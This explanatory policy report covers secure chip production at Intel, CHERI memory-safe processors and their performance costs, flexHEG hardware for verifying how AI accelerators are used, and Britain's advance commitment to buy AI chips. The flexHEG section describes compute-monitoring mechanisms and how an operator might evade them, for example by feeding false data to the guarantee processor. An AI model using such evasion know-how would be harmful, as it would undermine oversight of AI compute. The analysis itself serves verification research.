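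Outside customers paid Intel's foundry division $293 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $22 million a year earlier but still only 5 percent of the division's revenue. Fortinet, which Intel named in July as a foundry customer, uses an older process for its security processor.

No defence product made on 18A and no AI accelerator made under Secure Enclave has become public. The programme may have produced some in secret, but that seems unlikely given the payments so far. If it eventually supports 100,000 chips, the $3.17 billion would equal about $32,000 a chip, roughly the price of a commercial accelerator, excluding the cost of design and silicon.

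Defence contractors may also have trouble getting production capacity. Demand for Intel's server processors exceeds what it can make, and Tan has called increasing their supply the company's immediate priority. One of Intel's new Arizona factories is running, and the next should not open until 2028, according to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA cites. A contractor ordering a few thousand chips would have to compete with Intel's most profitable products, unless Secure Enclave reserves capacity for it or the government uses its Title I power to prioritise the order. No published terms show whether Secure Enclave reserves capacity.

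### One national supplier or several

Intel defends its position by arguing that it is the only American company that researches, develops and manufactures leading-edge chips. The argument is self-interested but fair. TSMC and Samsung develop new processes in Taiwan and South Korea and bring them to America later. If TSMC's Arizona factory were cut off from Taiwan, it might keep running for a while, but it would lose access to the engineers who solve its hardest problems and would not get the next process. Intel avoids that weakness because it does its research in Oregon.

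Concentrating orders also saves money. A layout drawn for one company's process does not work on another's, and Intel's 18A makes designs harder to move because it supplies power through the back of the chip. If redoing the layout and masks costs 30 percent of a $500 million design budget, a second supplier adds $150 million, or $15,000 a chip on an order of 10,000. The government would also have to pay for guards, audits and cleared staff twice.

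For a commercial accelerator, though, the same calculation goes against Intel. Nvidia and most other designers already design their chips for TSMC's processes, and TSMC already makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona. Moving one of those designs to Intel's 18A process would add the $15,000, which guarding part of TSMC's factory would avoid. The saving from a single supplier mainly applies to chips that defence contractors design from scratch.

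Intel's finances are the main reason to want an alternative. Its foundry division lost $28 billion between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, according to LaPedus's *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (2026). It lost another $1.9 billion in the following quarter, and at that rate the Secure Enclave award would cover about five months of losses. The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs* (2025) judged that Intel would be willing to have TSMC make parts of its future server chips if it found no customers for 14A, the process after 18A. Intel has since committed to high-volume production on 14A in 2028, and its losses are shrinking, so this looks less likely than it did a year ago. But the defence department has already seen one sole supplier, IBM, sell its factories and the next one stop developing new processes.

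Foreign ownership, the usual objection to TSMC or Samsung as a second supplier, is a weak reason on its own to refuse them. Congress allowed companies with headquarters abroad to win CHIPS Act awards for American sites, and the defence department already buys its most sensitive custom chips from the foreign-owned GlobalFoundries. Intel's two newest Arizona factories are themselves partly foreign-owned, through a venture in which Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, has a 49 percent stake. That stake probably poses little security risk because Intel directs the work there and has the right to buy all the output, which shows that control of a factory matters more than the nationality of its shareholders.

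TSMC would also be harder to accept on grounds of control. Many of its Arizona engineers come from Taiwan, and its process recipes and records belong to a parent company that American officials cannot inspect at will. A separate American subsidiary with its own cleared staff, like the one GlobalFoundries set up, would solve part of this problem, but it would not help with a fault that only engineers in Taiwan know how to fix. It is also unclear whether TSMC would want the work, since its Arizona customers already want more wafers than it can make.

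A cheaper way to reduce the dependence on Intel is to repeat RAMP-C at a second factory. The government could pay defence companies to run test chips and prototypes on TSMC's Arizona process while still buying guarded production only from Intel. Congress provided $3.5 billion for Secure Enclave and Intel's share is $3.17 billion, so up to $325 million may be left, minus the departments' administrative costs. Albon described Intel's award as the programme's "first task order", which suggests that officials left room for others. Contractors would then have an alternative to Intel, though switching factories would still require new masks and most of a year.

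## Research funding for secure processors and accelerators

The Secure Enclave award pays for guarded production but, as far as outsiders can tell, not for chip design. Work on designing security into chips has depended mostly on research budgets. The longest-running example is CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute. It attaches limits and permissions to every memory pointer, and after 16 years of funding it is just reaching products. Newer research on accelerators that can prove what they have computed has produced detailed designs but little hardware.

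### How CHERI stops a buffer overflow

A pointer is a number that gives the address of something in a computer's memory. Programs in C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and databases, use pointers constantly, and an ordinary processor does not check whether a pointer leads to the data the programmer meant. Attackers exploit this. Microsoft and Google attribute about 70 percent of their reliability and security problems to memory errors, as Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*

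CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces each 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit "capability" that contains the address, the limits of the memory a program may reach through it, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. An extra bit marks the capability as valid, and the processor clears that bit if a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data. A program can make new capabilities only from ones it already has, and it can narrow their limits but never widen them.

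Suppose a login program reserves 16 bytes for a user name, at addresses 1000 to 1015. The next byte, at address 1016, records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 meaning no. The programmer forgot to limit the length of the name, and an attacker types 17 characters.

On an ordinary processor, the program copies the characters one by one, and the seventeenth replaces the 0 at address 1016, which makes the attacker an administrator. On a CHERI processor, the capability for the name starts at 1000 and covers 16 bytes, so the processor writes the first 16 characters but raises an exception instead of writing the seventeenth. It also raises an exception if a program uses a forged capability or one without the right permission, according to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks programs for such faults before they run. The attacker cannot take over the login program this way but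 can still crash it, and a crash matters in a program that controls a missile or a substation.

The protection depends on how narrowly the limits are set. Some programs take one large block of memory and divide it up themselves, and by default a single capability then covers the whole block. If that block held both the name and the administrator byte, the overflow would succeed. Meignan--Masson and colleagues had to narrow such limits by hand when they adapted database code.

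Limits also do not help when a program uses memory it has already given back, because the old capability still looks correct. According to *The CHERI Research Centre (CRC)* (Watson, 2026), these "use-after-free" errors account for about half of memory-safety vulnerabilities. CHERI systems can search memory for old capabilities and cancel them, but the search takes time, and companies developing CHERI for commercial use have mostly started with enforcing limits, which is easier.

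### From DARPA to a British test board

DARPA began funding CHERI in 2010. *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*, by project leaders Watson, Moore and colleagues, puts DARPA's support at more than $30 million over three programmes. By 2015 the project had a prototype running on reprogrammable chips, which showed that the idea worked but not whether CHERI would fit a fast commercial processor. Arm, the British company whose designs are in most mobile phones, joined the project in 2014 but built a full chip only after the British government offered to pay part of the cost.

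In 2019 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes public research money, launched Digital Security by Design with £70 million of public funds and an expected £117 million from industry. Arm received £36 million to develop a prototype board called Morello, according to Design & Reuse's *Arm to Deliver CHERI-based Prototype to Tackle Security Threats*. By the time the programme ended in 2025, its public budget had grown by £13.5 million, according to UKRI's *Digital security by design*.

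British companies could test Morello from 2022, according to the University of Cambridge. Arm made Morello by adding CHERI to Neoverse N1, an existing server processor design, and the chip reached its target speed of 2.5 gigahertz. Watson and colleagues also report a computer-checked proof that the 60,000-line definition of the board's instruction set meets security goals such as confining malicious code. The proof covers only the definition, so a manufacturing fault or a hidden circuit could still defeat the protection in a real chip.

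Watson puts total investment in CHERI by the American and British governments and industry at over $300 million. Much of this came from companies. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) counted £238 million of private co-investment in the British programme, twice the target. But nearly £132 million of that was for research that companies such as Google and Microsoft did outside the funded projects, some of which they might have done anyway.

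The evaluators judged the programme a success against its original objectives, relying largely on project documents and interviews with sector experts and people who had run the programme or led its projects. But the programme did not reach its intended customers. Its planners expected Arm to put CHERI into a standard design, which would then spread to phones. The evaluators thought this unlikely in the medium term, because software companies would have to adapt an enormous amount of code and would not do so without demand from a major supplier. In July 2025 no product using the technology was on the market. VHSIC had a similar problem in the 1980s, when its chips worked years before any weapon used them.

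UKRI had meanwhile funded two test boards, Sonata and Symphony, with much smaller processors. They use RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can adopt without involving Arm. The first commercial CHERI products came from this RISC-V work, so the boards, a late addition to the programme, did more for adoption than its main investment.

### The cost in speed and memory

Performance measurements on Morello vary widely, partly because Arm adapted an existing processor and did not have time to tune it. In *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023) examined the causes one at a time by running a standard set of test programs on copies of the design in reprogrammable chips. CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results* gives the average slowdown at each step.

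| Version tested | Extra running time |
|---|---|
| Morello as built | 28.0% |
| With software that avoids a fault in how Morello predicts jumps | 15.0% |
| Also with a hardware fix for a check that delayed other instructions | 7.4% |
| Also with a longer queue for writes to memory | 5.7% |
| Estimate for a future processor tuned for CHERI | 1.8 to 3.0% |

The last row is a modelled estimate for a processor that nobody has built. The researchers ran ordinary programs with pointers padded to double width, which imitates CHERI's main unavoidable overhead. Several of the researchers work for Arm or designed CHERI.

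Meignan--Masson and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, had no such connection and tested real databases on the Morello board. Redis ran 5 percent slower and LevelDB 53 percent slower. In the worst small test, operations on a queue shared by two threads took almost ten times as long, though the slowdown shrank with more threads. These results include the effects of Morello's known faults, so they probably overstate the slowdown on a tuned processor.

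The same study tested a cheaper alternative, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which commercial chips already include. It gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and checks that the pointer's tag matches. The slowdown was around 10 percent. But a stray pointer's tag will match by chance about one time in 16, so an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get through. CHERI blocks every out-of-bounds write, which matters more to defence buyers than to retailers.

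The extra memory CHERI uses depends on how many pointers a program stores. In a list where each entry holds an 8-byte number and a pointer to the next entry, an entry normally takes 16 bytes. With CHERI it takes 32, because the pointer doubles to 16 bytes and has to start at an address divisible by 16. A table of a million numbers needs only one pointer, so it grows by just 8 bytes. An AI model's weights are tables of this kind, so on an AI server the extra memory would go mostly to the operating system and supporting programs.

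Protection against use-after-free errors adds more overhead. Watson reports about 10 percent for some workloads, but industry will tolerate about 2 percent. *PoisonCap* (2026) tests a new method that marks freed memory as unusable. The new method ran no slower than the existing one, but the test did not yet measure all the savings its designers hope for.

Adapting one program to CHERI can be easy. Meignan--Masson and colleagues moved Redis, which has 281,000 lines of code, by adding 140 lines and removing 33. They could not move MySQL because it depends on the encryption library OpenSSL, which had no suitable CHERI version. A phone runs thousands of programs with dependencies like this, which helps explain why the evaluators thought the work prohibitive even though each program needs few changes.

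### Products and new public money

The CHERI chips now coming to market are small processors for embedded devices. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by a founder of the British company SCI Semiconductor, reports that the company had its first ICENI chips running on a development board at up to 250 megahertz by March 2026. The company had planned mass production for 2026. Codasip, a European company, licenses CHERI processor designs, and in November 2025 the British chip company EnSilica agreed to put one into a chip for general sale (Codasip, 2025). Codasip also began offering physical hardware because many defence and infrastructure customers asked for it, the company says in CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI*.

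CHERI is further behind on servers. In October 2026 Meignan--Masson and colleagues described it as available only on research hardware, and nobody appears to sell a CHERI processor that could run an AI server.

The British government continued its support in 2025 by funding the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge, where more than 30 people work on standards, reference designs and unsolved research problems. It also hired PA Consulting to run a deployment programme until March 2030. According to *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026), four projects were due to start in April 2026: one to protect the displays of high-security workstations, one to protect a timing and positioning module for defence, and two to protect equipment on the electricity grid. PA collected 15 letters of support from companies and other organisations. Such letters are much weaker than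 orders, and Ravishankar reports that suppliers respond most strongly when several buyers signal interest together.

In June 2026 the UK government added an £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme as part of its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). It funds joint work by government, industry and universities on secure AI hardware, including memory security, and on turning research into commercial products. The plan describes CHERI favourably but does not name recipients or set milestones. The programme's budget is half of what Arm received for the Morello board alone and under 2 percent of the plan's £1.1 billion. The plan's advance commitment to buy AI chips is eight times larger. The programme is therefore big enough to adapt software or test a design, but far too small to develop a secure accelerator.

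It is also unclear how CHERI would work in an accelerator. Watson lists the question among the centre's open research problems, and an earlier British project, CAPcelerate, studied it. One promising place to use CHERI is in the small control processors inside the accelerator. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 of these RISC-V-based processors on each graphics processor. A CHERI standard for RISC-V was close to approval in March 2026. If Nvidia adopted it, CHERI could protect the chip's built-in software without slowing the circuits that do the arithmetic.

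### Accelerators that can prove what they compute

CHERI protects a computer's owner from attackers, while flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to let other people check how the owner uses it. Remote attestation already lets a chip report which software it is running, and a flexHEG would add proof about the work itself, such as how much computation went into training a model. Britain's research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on the idea, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) discusses using flexHEGs to verify international agreements. A government might accept limits on dangerous AI work if it could check that its rivals kept to them, but no country wants foreign inspectors reading its models.

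The design has four parts.

- A guarantee processor, a small and simple chip, sits beside the accelerator, checks the work against agreed rules and signs statements about it.
- An interlock is a point on the data path that all instructions and traffic must pass through. The guarantee processor can read the traffic there, block it or encrypt it.
- A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the hardware. If someone breaks in, it wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the accelerator.
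- The design and code of the guarantee processor are open, so anyone can look for back doors.

Suppose two governments agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each accelerator has an interlock that counts operations from zero. When accelerator A sends data to accelerator B, A's interlock attaches a log of how many operations each contributing accelerator has done, and B's interlock copies it. If A has done 500 operations and B then does 300, the log is "A 500, B 300". When B sends its result back, A's interlock still counts 800 in total. If each interlock kept only a running total, A's would add B's 800 to its own 500 and get 1,300, counting A's 500 operations twice.

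At the end of a training run, the guarantee processors can certify that the total computation stayed under the limit without revealing the model or the exact total. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that a log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. They also consider a developer who stops at the limit and restarts from a saved copy as if it were a new model. If the interlock accepted saved data only after three months, reaching ten times the limit would take more than two years.

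The count depends on knowing what the accelerator did. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, the operator's software declares each operation and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample. They suggest a processor with about 1/192 of the power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one operation in 192 and the operator had misreported 1,000, the chance of missing every one would be (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5 percent. This works only if the operator cannot predict the sample or feed the processor false data. Petrie and Aarne list the second risk as a question for further research.

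Even a perfect record of a computation would not show what the results are for. For example, an AI model that searches software for weaknesses does the same computation whether the user wants to fix or exploit them.

### What can go on existing hardware

| Change | What it involves | Main weakness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the host processor record the work and sign the record with keys in the hardware. | The owner can run other software without the checks. | Partly available in 2025 |
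| Firmware | A manufacturer updates the built-in code of a chip already in the server. | Only the manufacturer can sign the update, and a skilled attacker may get round the signature check. | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Added hardware | An operator fits a new network card or plug-in board, and an enclosure. | An attacker can separate it from the accelerator more easily. | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
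| New chip | The designer builds the guarantee processor into the accelerator. | It does nothing for chips already in use. | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The estimate for a new chip combines one to four years to change the leading designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new accelerators to replace the old ones in frontier AI work.

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the best component for outsiders to modify. It handles traffic between servers, and some data centre operators already fit their own. Amazon uses its cards as a security barrier between customers. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that encrypting traffic to the wider network at the card would take only about 0.5 percent of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, compared with 11 percent for encrypting everything that passes between the accelerator and its memory. However, a network card cannot monitor work that stays inside one server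 unless it can also read the accelerator's memory.

The enclosure can also be retrofitted to existing hardware. Its walls would contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. A sensor that detects the change could then discharge a capacitor into the chip and burn it out. Scattering thousands or millions of tiny fuses through the accelerator is more reliable but requires a new chip.

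Heat and repairs make the enclosure difficult to design. A leading accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without leaving a way in for tools. Opening the enclosure for repairs would weaken its security. If each accelerator had a 5 percent chance of needing a repair in a given year, an enclosure around one accelerator would probably stay shut all year, but an enclosure around a rack of 72 would have only a 2.5 percent chance of staying shut. Designers would have to include spare accelerators so that broken ones could be left inside.

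Petrie and Aarne believe that a hostile state can probably break into today's best enclosures. They therefore recommend starting with seals, cameras and enclosures that show signs of tampering. These might not stop an attack on one accelerator, but an attacker would struggle to open thousands without anyone noticing.

### What it would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million if a group outside the chip companies developed it.

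| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows tampering | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing chips | 12 to 44 |
| Accurate record of the computation | about 24 |
| Automatic checks on that record | 14 or more |

These add up to 52 to 92 person-years, which would cost about $16 million to $28 million at $300,000 per person-year. The rest of the budget could pay for making test chips, hiring people to attack the system and fitting it to real data centres. The top of the range is a fifth of the cost of designing an advanced accelerator, and it excludes making the devices in volume. Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators might accept added costs of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary use and 5 percent if regulations required it, which is $300 to $1,500 on a $30,000 accelerator.

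The time estimates look more doubtful than the cost. The reports' target was large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data centres. Two to four years from April 2025 would have meant 2027 to 2029, even with all the money provided at once. CHERI took about 12 years from its first grant to Morello. FlexHEGs would need fewer software changes than CHERI, but they would need help from the companies that make accelerators and run data centres, and those companies have as little reason to volunteer as the phone makers did.

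### Who might pay

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes either a DARPA-style programme or a dedicated research organisation. In a DARPA-style programme, an official would typically hire several teams for a few years and drop those that missed their milestones. A dedicated organisation would employ one full-time team with a single goal. Competing teams would suit the enclosure, because hired attackers could compare rival designs directly. A single team would probably handle the other three projects better, because they depend heavily on each other. The automatic checks need the record of the computation, and the record needs a trustworthy processor.

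The Federation of American Scientists, which publishes policy proposals by outside experts, released Kraprayoon's plan for a research consortium. The plan covers AI security broadly, so secure hardware would have to compete with other subjects for funding.

Philanthropic funders could pay for the smaller projects. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invited applications for flexHEG research in 2024. On the same assumption about salaries, the enclosure project would cost between $600,000 and $3 million, which a private foundation could afford. A foundation can also start sooner than a government and fund work that no government agency has asked for, but it cannot order accelerators or require a chip company to cooperate.

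Petrie and colleagues also want governments to create demand, which the British CHERI programme lacked. They suggest requiring tamper protection and attestation in chips used for high-security government work and in chips exported to countries where they might be diverted. Their main example of an export rule was the American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. Government purchasing is now the more dependable source of demand. However, the purchasing department would first need a standard for tamper protection, and Petrie and colleagues found none suitable for AI accelerators.

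### What exists so far

The flexHEG hardware that Petrie and Aarne say already exists is a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. Power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, and its pattern can indicate what kind of work the accelerator is doing, but it cannot show which model the accelerator is training or on what data.

Companies have also built useful components for commercial reasons. Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts data and attests to the software on its accelerators. In April 2025, the version that Petrie and Aarne examined worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using such features to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for security chips, could be starting points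 for a guarantee processor.

Public money has gone to work related to flexHEGs. The published description of Britain's £18 million programme does not mention flexHEGs, and OBSIDIA's planned CHIPS Act award would fund the inspection of parts. Nobody appears to have announced a complete flexHEG or a public programme on the scale that Petrie and Aarne proposed.

### Objections

A guarantee processor would give attackers a new target, since it can read the accelerator's data and shut the accelerator down. Petrie and Aarne reply that a small open chip is much easier to check than an accelerator. They also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same code on all of them and following the majority. This defends well against one dishonest factory, but a mistake in the code would affect all three processors. Inspectors comparing a chip with the open design could still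 miss a swap of the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found, though those cells are easier to leave out of a simple chip than a commercial accelerator.

The self-destruct mechanism also carries risks. If false alarms destroyed one accelerator in a thousand each year, an operator with 100,000 would lose 100 of them, worth $3 million. That is affordable for a fleet that cost $3 billion, though each loss could interrupt a training run. Sabotage is a greater worry. Petrie and colleagues would keep the mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but a saboteur inside the building could still trigger it with a drill.

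Chip companies may worry about losing foreign buyers, who could suspect that the guarantee processor in an American accelerator lets the United States turn it off. An open design lets buyers look for such a mechanism, and they can take apart a sample of chips to check that they match the design. The processor could also refuse any update that lacks signatures from several governments. These safeguards might reassure a buyer who already wants the accelerator, but they give nobody a reason to prefer it to a similar one without a guarantee processor. FlexHEGs would help sales mainly where governments would otherwise forbid them. CNAS suggested such a trade, offering export access in return for security features.

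The objection about surveillance and abuse is harder to answer. Petrie and colleagues concede that worldwide control over computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that a flexHEG that only verifies claims gives governments no new power to coerce anyone, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. The second point is weak, because a government is more likely to use surveillance built into every accelerator than surveillance it has to organise itself. The first is stronger, but the same hardware can also enforce rules, and a firmware update could switch it from verifying to enforcing. Under one proposal, accelerators would stop working unless they received a new licence every few months, giving whoever issued the licences great power.

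The designers could limit that power by building in a minimum level of use that no update could take away. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if someone later found a security flaw in the permanent part, nobody could repair it without the cooperation of the accelerators' owners, including any who wanted to exploit the flaw.

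## Britain's advance commitment to buy AI chips

Public money funded CHERI's development as far as a working server chip, but the big phone and software companies did not adopt it. For AI accelerators, the British government has tried committing to buy chips before anyone has made them. In November 2025 it promised to spend up to £100 million on inference chips, which run AI models after training, and in June 2026 it raised the sum to £150 million. By early December 2026 it had not announced a winner.

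### The theory

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a future product if it meets a standard. Without a binding commitment, a buyer can promise a good price before a company develops a product, then push the price down towards the cost of making one more unit after the company has spent the money. The company would accept the lower price because it would rather recover a little than nothing. A company that expects this will not develop the product. A contract that fixes the price and the standard beforehand stops the buyer from lowering the price later.

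Suppose a product costs N to develop and has a probability p of working. If it works, the company earns V from ordinary customers and M from the promised purchases, both after production costs. The company should start if p × (V + M) is at least N. The commitment changes the decision only when V alone is too small and V + M is enough. If V alone is enough, the buyer rewards the company for something it would have done anyway. If V + M is too small, the company doesn't start and the buyer spends nothing. The buyer usually knows neither p nor V, so choosing the size of the promise is largely guesswork.

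### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-known advance commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. A vaccine had been on sale in America since 2000, but the poorest countries could not afford it and manufacturers had no reason to build factories for them. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Italy gave the most, $635 million, followed by Britain with $485 million.

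The donors first published a standard that required a vaccine to cover the strains behind at least 60 percent of serious pneumococcal disease in the region that would use it, and to include three named strains. Gavi, the international vaccine fund, and the countries using the vaccine then paid up to $3.50 a dose for ten years. The donors' fund added another $3.50 a dose until the company had used up its share of the $1.5 billion.

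A company's share depended on how much it promised to supply, measured against a target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, which earned each a share of $225 million. That paid the extra $3.50 on about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million each would supply over ten years. Each company received this money early, while it was paying for its factory, and then had to keep selling at $3.50 or less.

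The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated in 2020 that the pneumococcal vaccines had reached over 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. They also found that poor countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years faster on these vaccines than on rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. Kremer had promoted advance market commitments for years, so he was not a neutral judge, and the two vaccines could have spread at different speeds for other reasons.

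Critics such as Donald Light, a health policy researcher, argued that the donors had mostly rewarded companies for vaccines they had already developed. GSK's vaccine won European approval in March 2009, before the donors signed, and Pfizer's followed within a year, so the scheme cannot have caused that research. At most it persuaded the two companies to build capacity sooner and sell cheaply. The third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, came later, agreeing in 2020 to charge $2 a dose. It is better evidence that a commitment can draw in a new producer, although that took a decade.

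### What Britain promised

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the original promise to a House of Lords committee in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025). The government would be the "first customer" for promising British companies and buy their chips for public supercomputers once the chips met a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, admitted that £100 million "sounds small" beside American and Chinese spending. Her department had modelled the promise on Britain's purchases of COVID vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*.

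The COVID vaccine purchases are a slightly misleading model. Britain paid part of the price of several vaccines before their trials had finished and could not recover that money if a vaccine failed, so taxpayers carried much of the risk. Under the pneumococcal scheme, a company earned nothing until it delivered. The government has not published the payment terms for the chips, and whether they follow the COVID or the pneumococcal model would matter a great deal to a start-up.

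The AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 assigned the chips to a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers and small companies free computing. The plan also funds prototypes and investments.

| Money | What it pays for | Type | Published condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150 million | New inference chips, running by early 2028 | Pull | They must outperform the best current hardware |
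| £250 million | Further specialised hardware for the supercomputer's second phase, due in 2029–30 | Pull, if the government pays on delivery | None yet |
| £350 million | Established companies' hardware, the data centre and related costs | Ordinary purchase | None yet |
| £120 million | Prototypes, joint research and testing | Push | Support goes to companies based in Britain |
| Up to £150 million | A venture fund run by Playground Global, an American investment firm | Push | The fund will invest in hardware companies based in Britain |

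The rest of the £1.1 billion consists of £80 million for training and £18 million for the hardware security programme. Established vendors and the building could therefore receive more than twice as much as the advance commitment.

The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026) defines an advance market commitment as binding and based on "pre-agreed technical specifications". The only published standard for the hardware the government promises to buy is that it "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". The document doesn't specify a speed, price or energy use, or list the AI models the hardware must run. The government may have given bidders more detail in private.

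The vaccine scheme let any company that met the standard claim a share, whereas Britain planned to award its money in summer 2026 for chips that would start work in early 2028. Officials would have to choose one or more suppliers before they could test the finished chips at scale, so the contract would be closer to a conditional order than to an open offer.

### No announced winner

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to possible hosts for the supercomputer, was the last official statement on timing. On 29 July 2026 it still said that the award would come "this summer". The government does not appear to have announced a winner since. It publicised its investments in two obvious candidates, the British chip designers Olix and Fractile, in July and November, but mentioned no chip order either time.

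On 2 December the government named two winners of a different scheme, the £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme. Arondite will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and Doubleword will try to make the state's AI computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. The contracts are for developing technology, mostly software, and do not include supplying accelerators for the supercomputer.

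A change of government may explain the silence. Andy Burnham's new administration was breaking up the department responsible for the scheme in July, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions*. Officials could also have signed a contract without publicising it. That month UKRI used the national security exemption in procurement law to exclude the purchase of another national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, from public tendering. But a delay is likelier than a secret contract, because secrecy would defeat much of the purpose of the chip commitment, since a start-up wants to show other customers that a government has bought its product.

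### Why chips are harder than vaccines

The donors could spread their purchases over ten years because a vaccine that works in 2010 still works in 2020. AI chips go out of date faster. Nvidia moved its accelerators through four generations of manufacturing technology in less than a decade. If the best inference hardware improved by 40 percent a year, it would become about 1.66 times as good over the 18 months between the planned award and the planned start. A chip 1.5 times as good as the best hardware of summer 2026 would then be behind when it went into service.

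Officials can fix the benchmark at the date of the contract, which gives the company a clear target but may leave researchers with outdated chips. They can instead require the chip to beat whatever is on sale in 2028, which protects researchers but forces the company to predict how well Nvidia's future products will perform. A contract could share the risk by paying according to the chip's measured output relative to a rival's on the delivery date, with a minimum price. Nothing published shows which approach the government prefers.

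Chip performance can also be measured in several ways. If one chip writes 1,000 words a second for each of 10 users and another writes 50 words a second for each of 1,000 users, the first is 20 times faster for each user, but the second produces five times as many words in total. Either maker could claim to have the better chip, and the ranking might change again after accounting for price, electricity use or the size of the model. A company could also tune its chip to the AI models in the test but run newer ones badly. The vaccine standard was much simpler, because scientists had already agreed on which strains caused most of the disease.

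Britain could test the chips at the Scaling Inference Lab, which runs new AI hardware on real workloads. The research agency ARIA has put £50 million into the lab, and the plan adds at least £20 million. Independent testing gives losing companies less reason to suspect officials of favouritism.

The largest difference is that vaccine makers had poor customers, whereas the buyers of AI chips include some of the richest companies in the world. A good inference chip does not need a government to create a market. The UK government argues more narrowly in its plan that start-ups struggle to get a first customer when established suppliers dominate, and that deployment in a public system would prove the product to other buyers. This is plausible because customers have already written software for Nvidia's chips and risk expensive delays if an unfamiliar supplier fails.

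### What £150 million is worth to a start-up

Suppose a start-up needs $500 million to design an advanced accelerator, an industry estimate that Reuters reported. That is about £360 million at the exchange rate the government used in June. Suppose also that producing each chip costs half its price and that the company has a 50% chance of meeting the benchmark.

If the company wins the whole £150 million, £75 million remains after production costs, about a fifth of the design cost. The money arrives in 2028, so it is worth about £61 million in 2026 to a company whose investors expect 15 percent a year. Ignoring the delay, a company with an even chance of success needs £720 million of profit if it succeeds, because 0.5 × £720 million equals the £360 million design cost. Since the commitment supplies £75 million of that profit, it changes the decision only for a company that expects between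 £645 million and £720 million from its other customers. A company that expects less should still not start, and one that expects more would have started anyway.

The result depends heavily on the design cost. If a cheaper chip could meet the benchmark for £100 million, the company would need £200 million if it succeeded, and the commitment would supply more than a third of that. If officials split the order between two companies, the commitment would supply half as large a share of what each needs. The commitment therefore suits a small company with an unusual and fairly cheap design better than a company designing a direct rival to Nvidia's largest accelerators. One such small company is Lumai in Oxford, which wants to do AI arithmetic with light.

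Fractile shows how fast private demand can overtake the public offer. It reportedly has an order worth about $250 million (£180 million) from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which is a fifth more than the entire British commitment. Anthropic can also tell Fractile exactly which models the chips must run. In November, investors valued Fractile at over £5 billion, which suggests that they expect profits far above the £720 million in the example. If Fractile won the British contract, the government would probably be paying for a chip that would have been developed anyway, as critics said of the vaccines.

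A public order could still be useful to Fractile. In August 2026 Anthropic, Fractile's largest known customer, planned to build its own chip design team, so it may become a competitor. Researchers on a public supercomputer would also run a wider mix of programs than one AI company does, which might expose faults earlier. Joost Verbek of Oriole Networks, a British company that links chips with light, said in Raconteur's *UK AI funding* that the important change was the government becoming a customer as well as an investor.

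### British suppliers and foreign factories

The government has described the beneficiaries in different ways. Narayan's letter of November 2025 was about helping British start-ups. By June 2026 the £150 million was for "novel chips from innovative startups and British firms", and RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether those were one group or two. The press release described British companies only as "well placed to compete". Raconteur found no requirement to buy from them, and noted that several prominent British chip companies have foreign owners.

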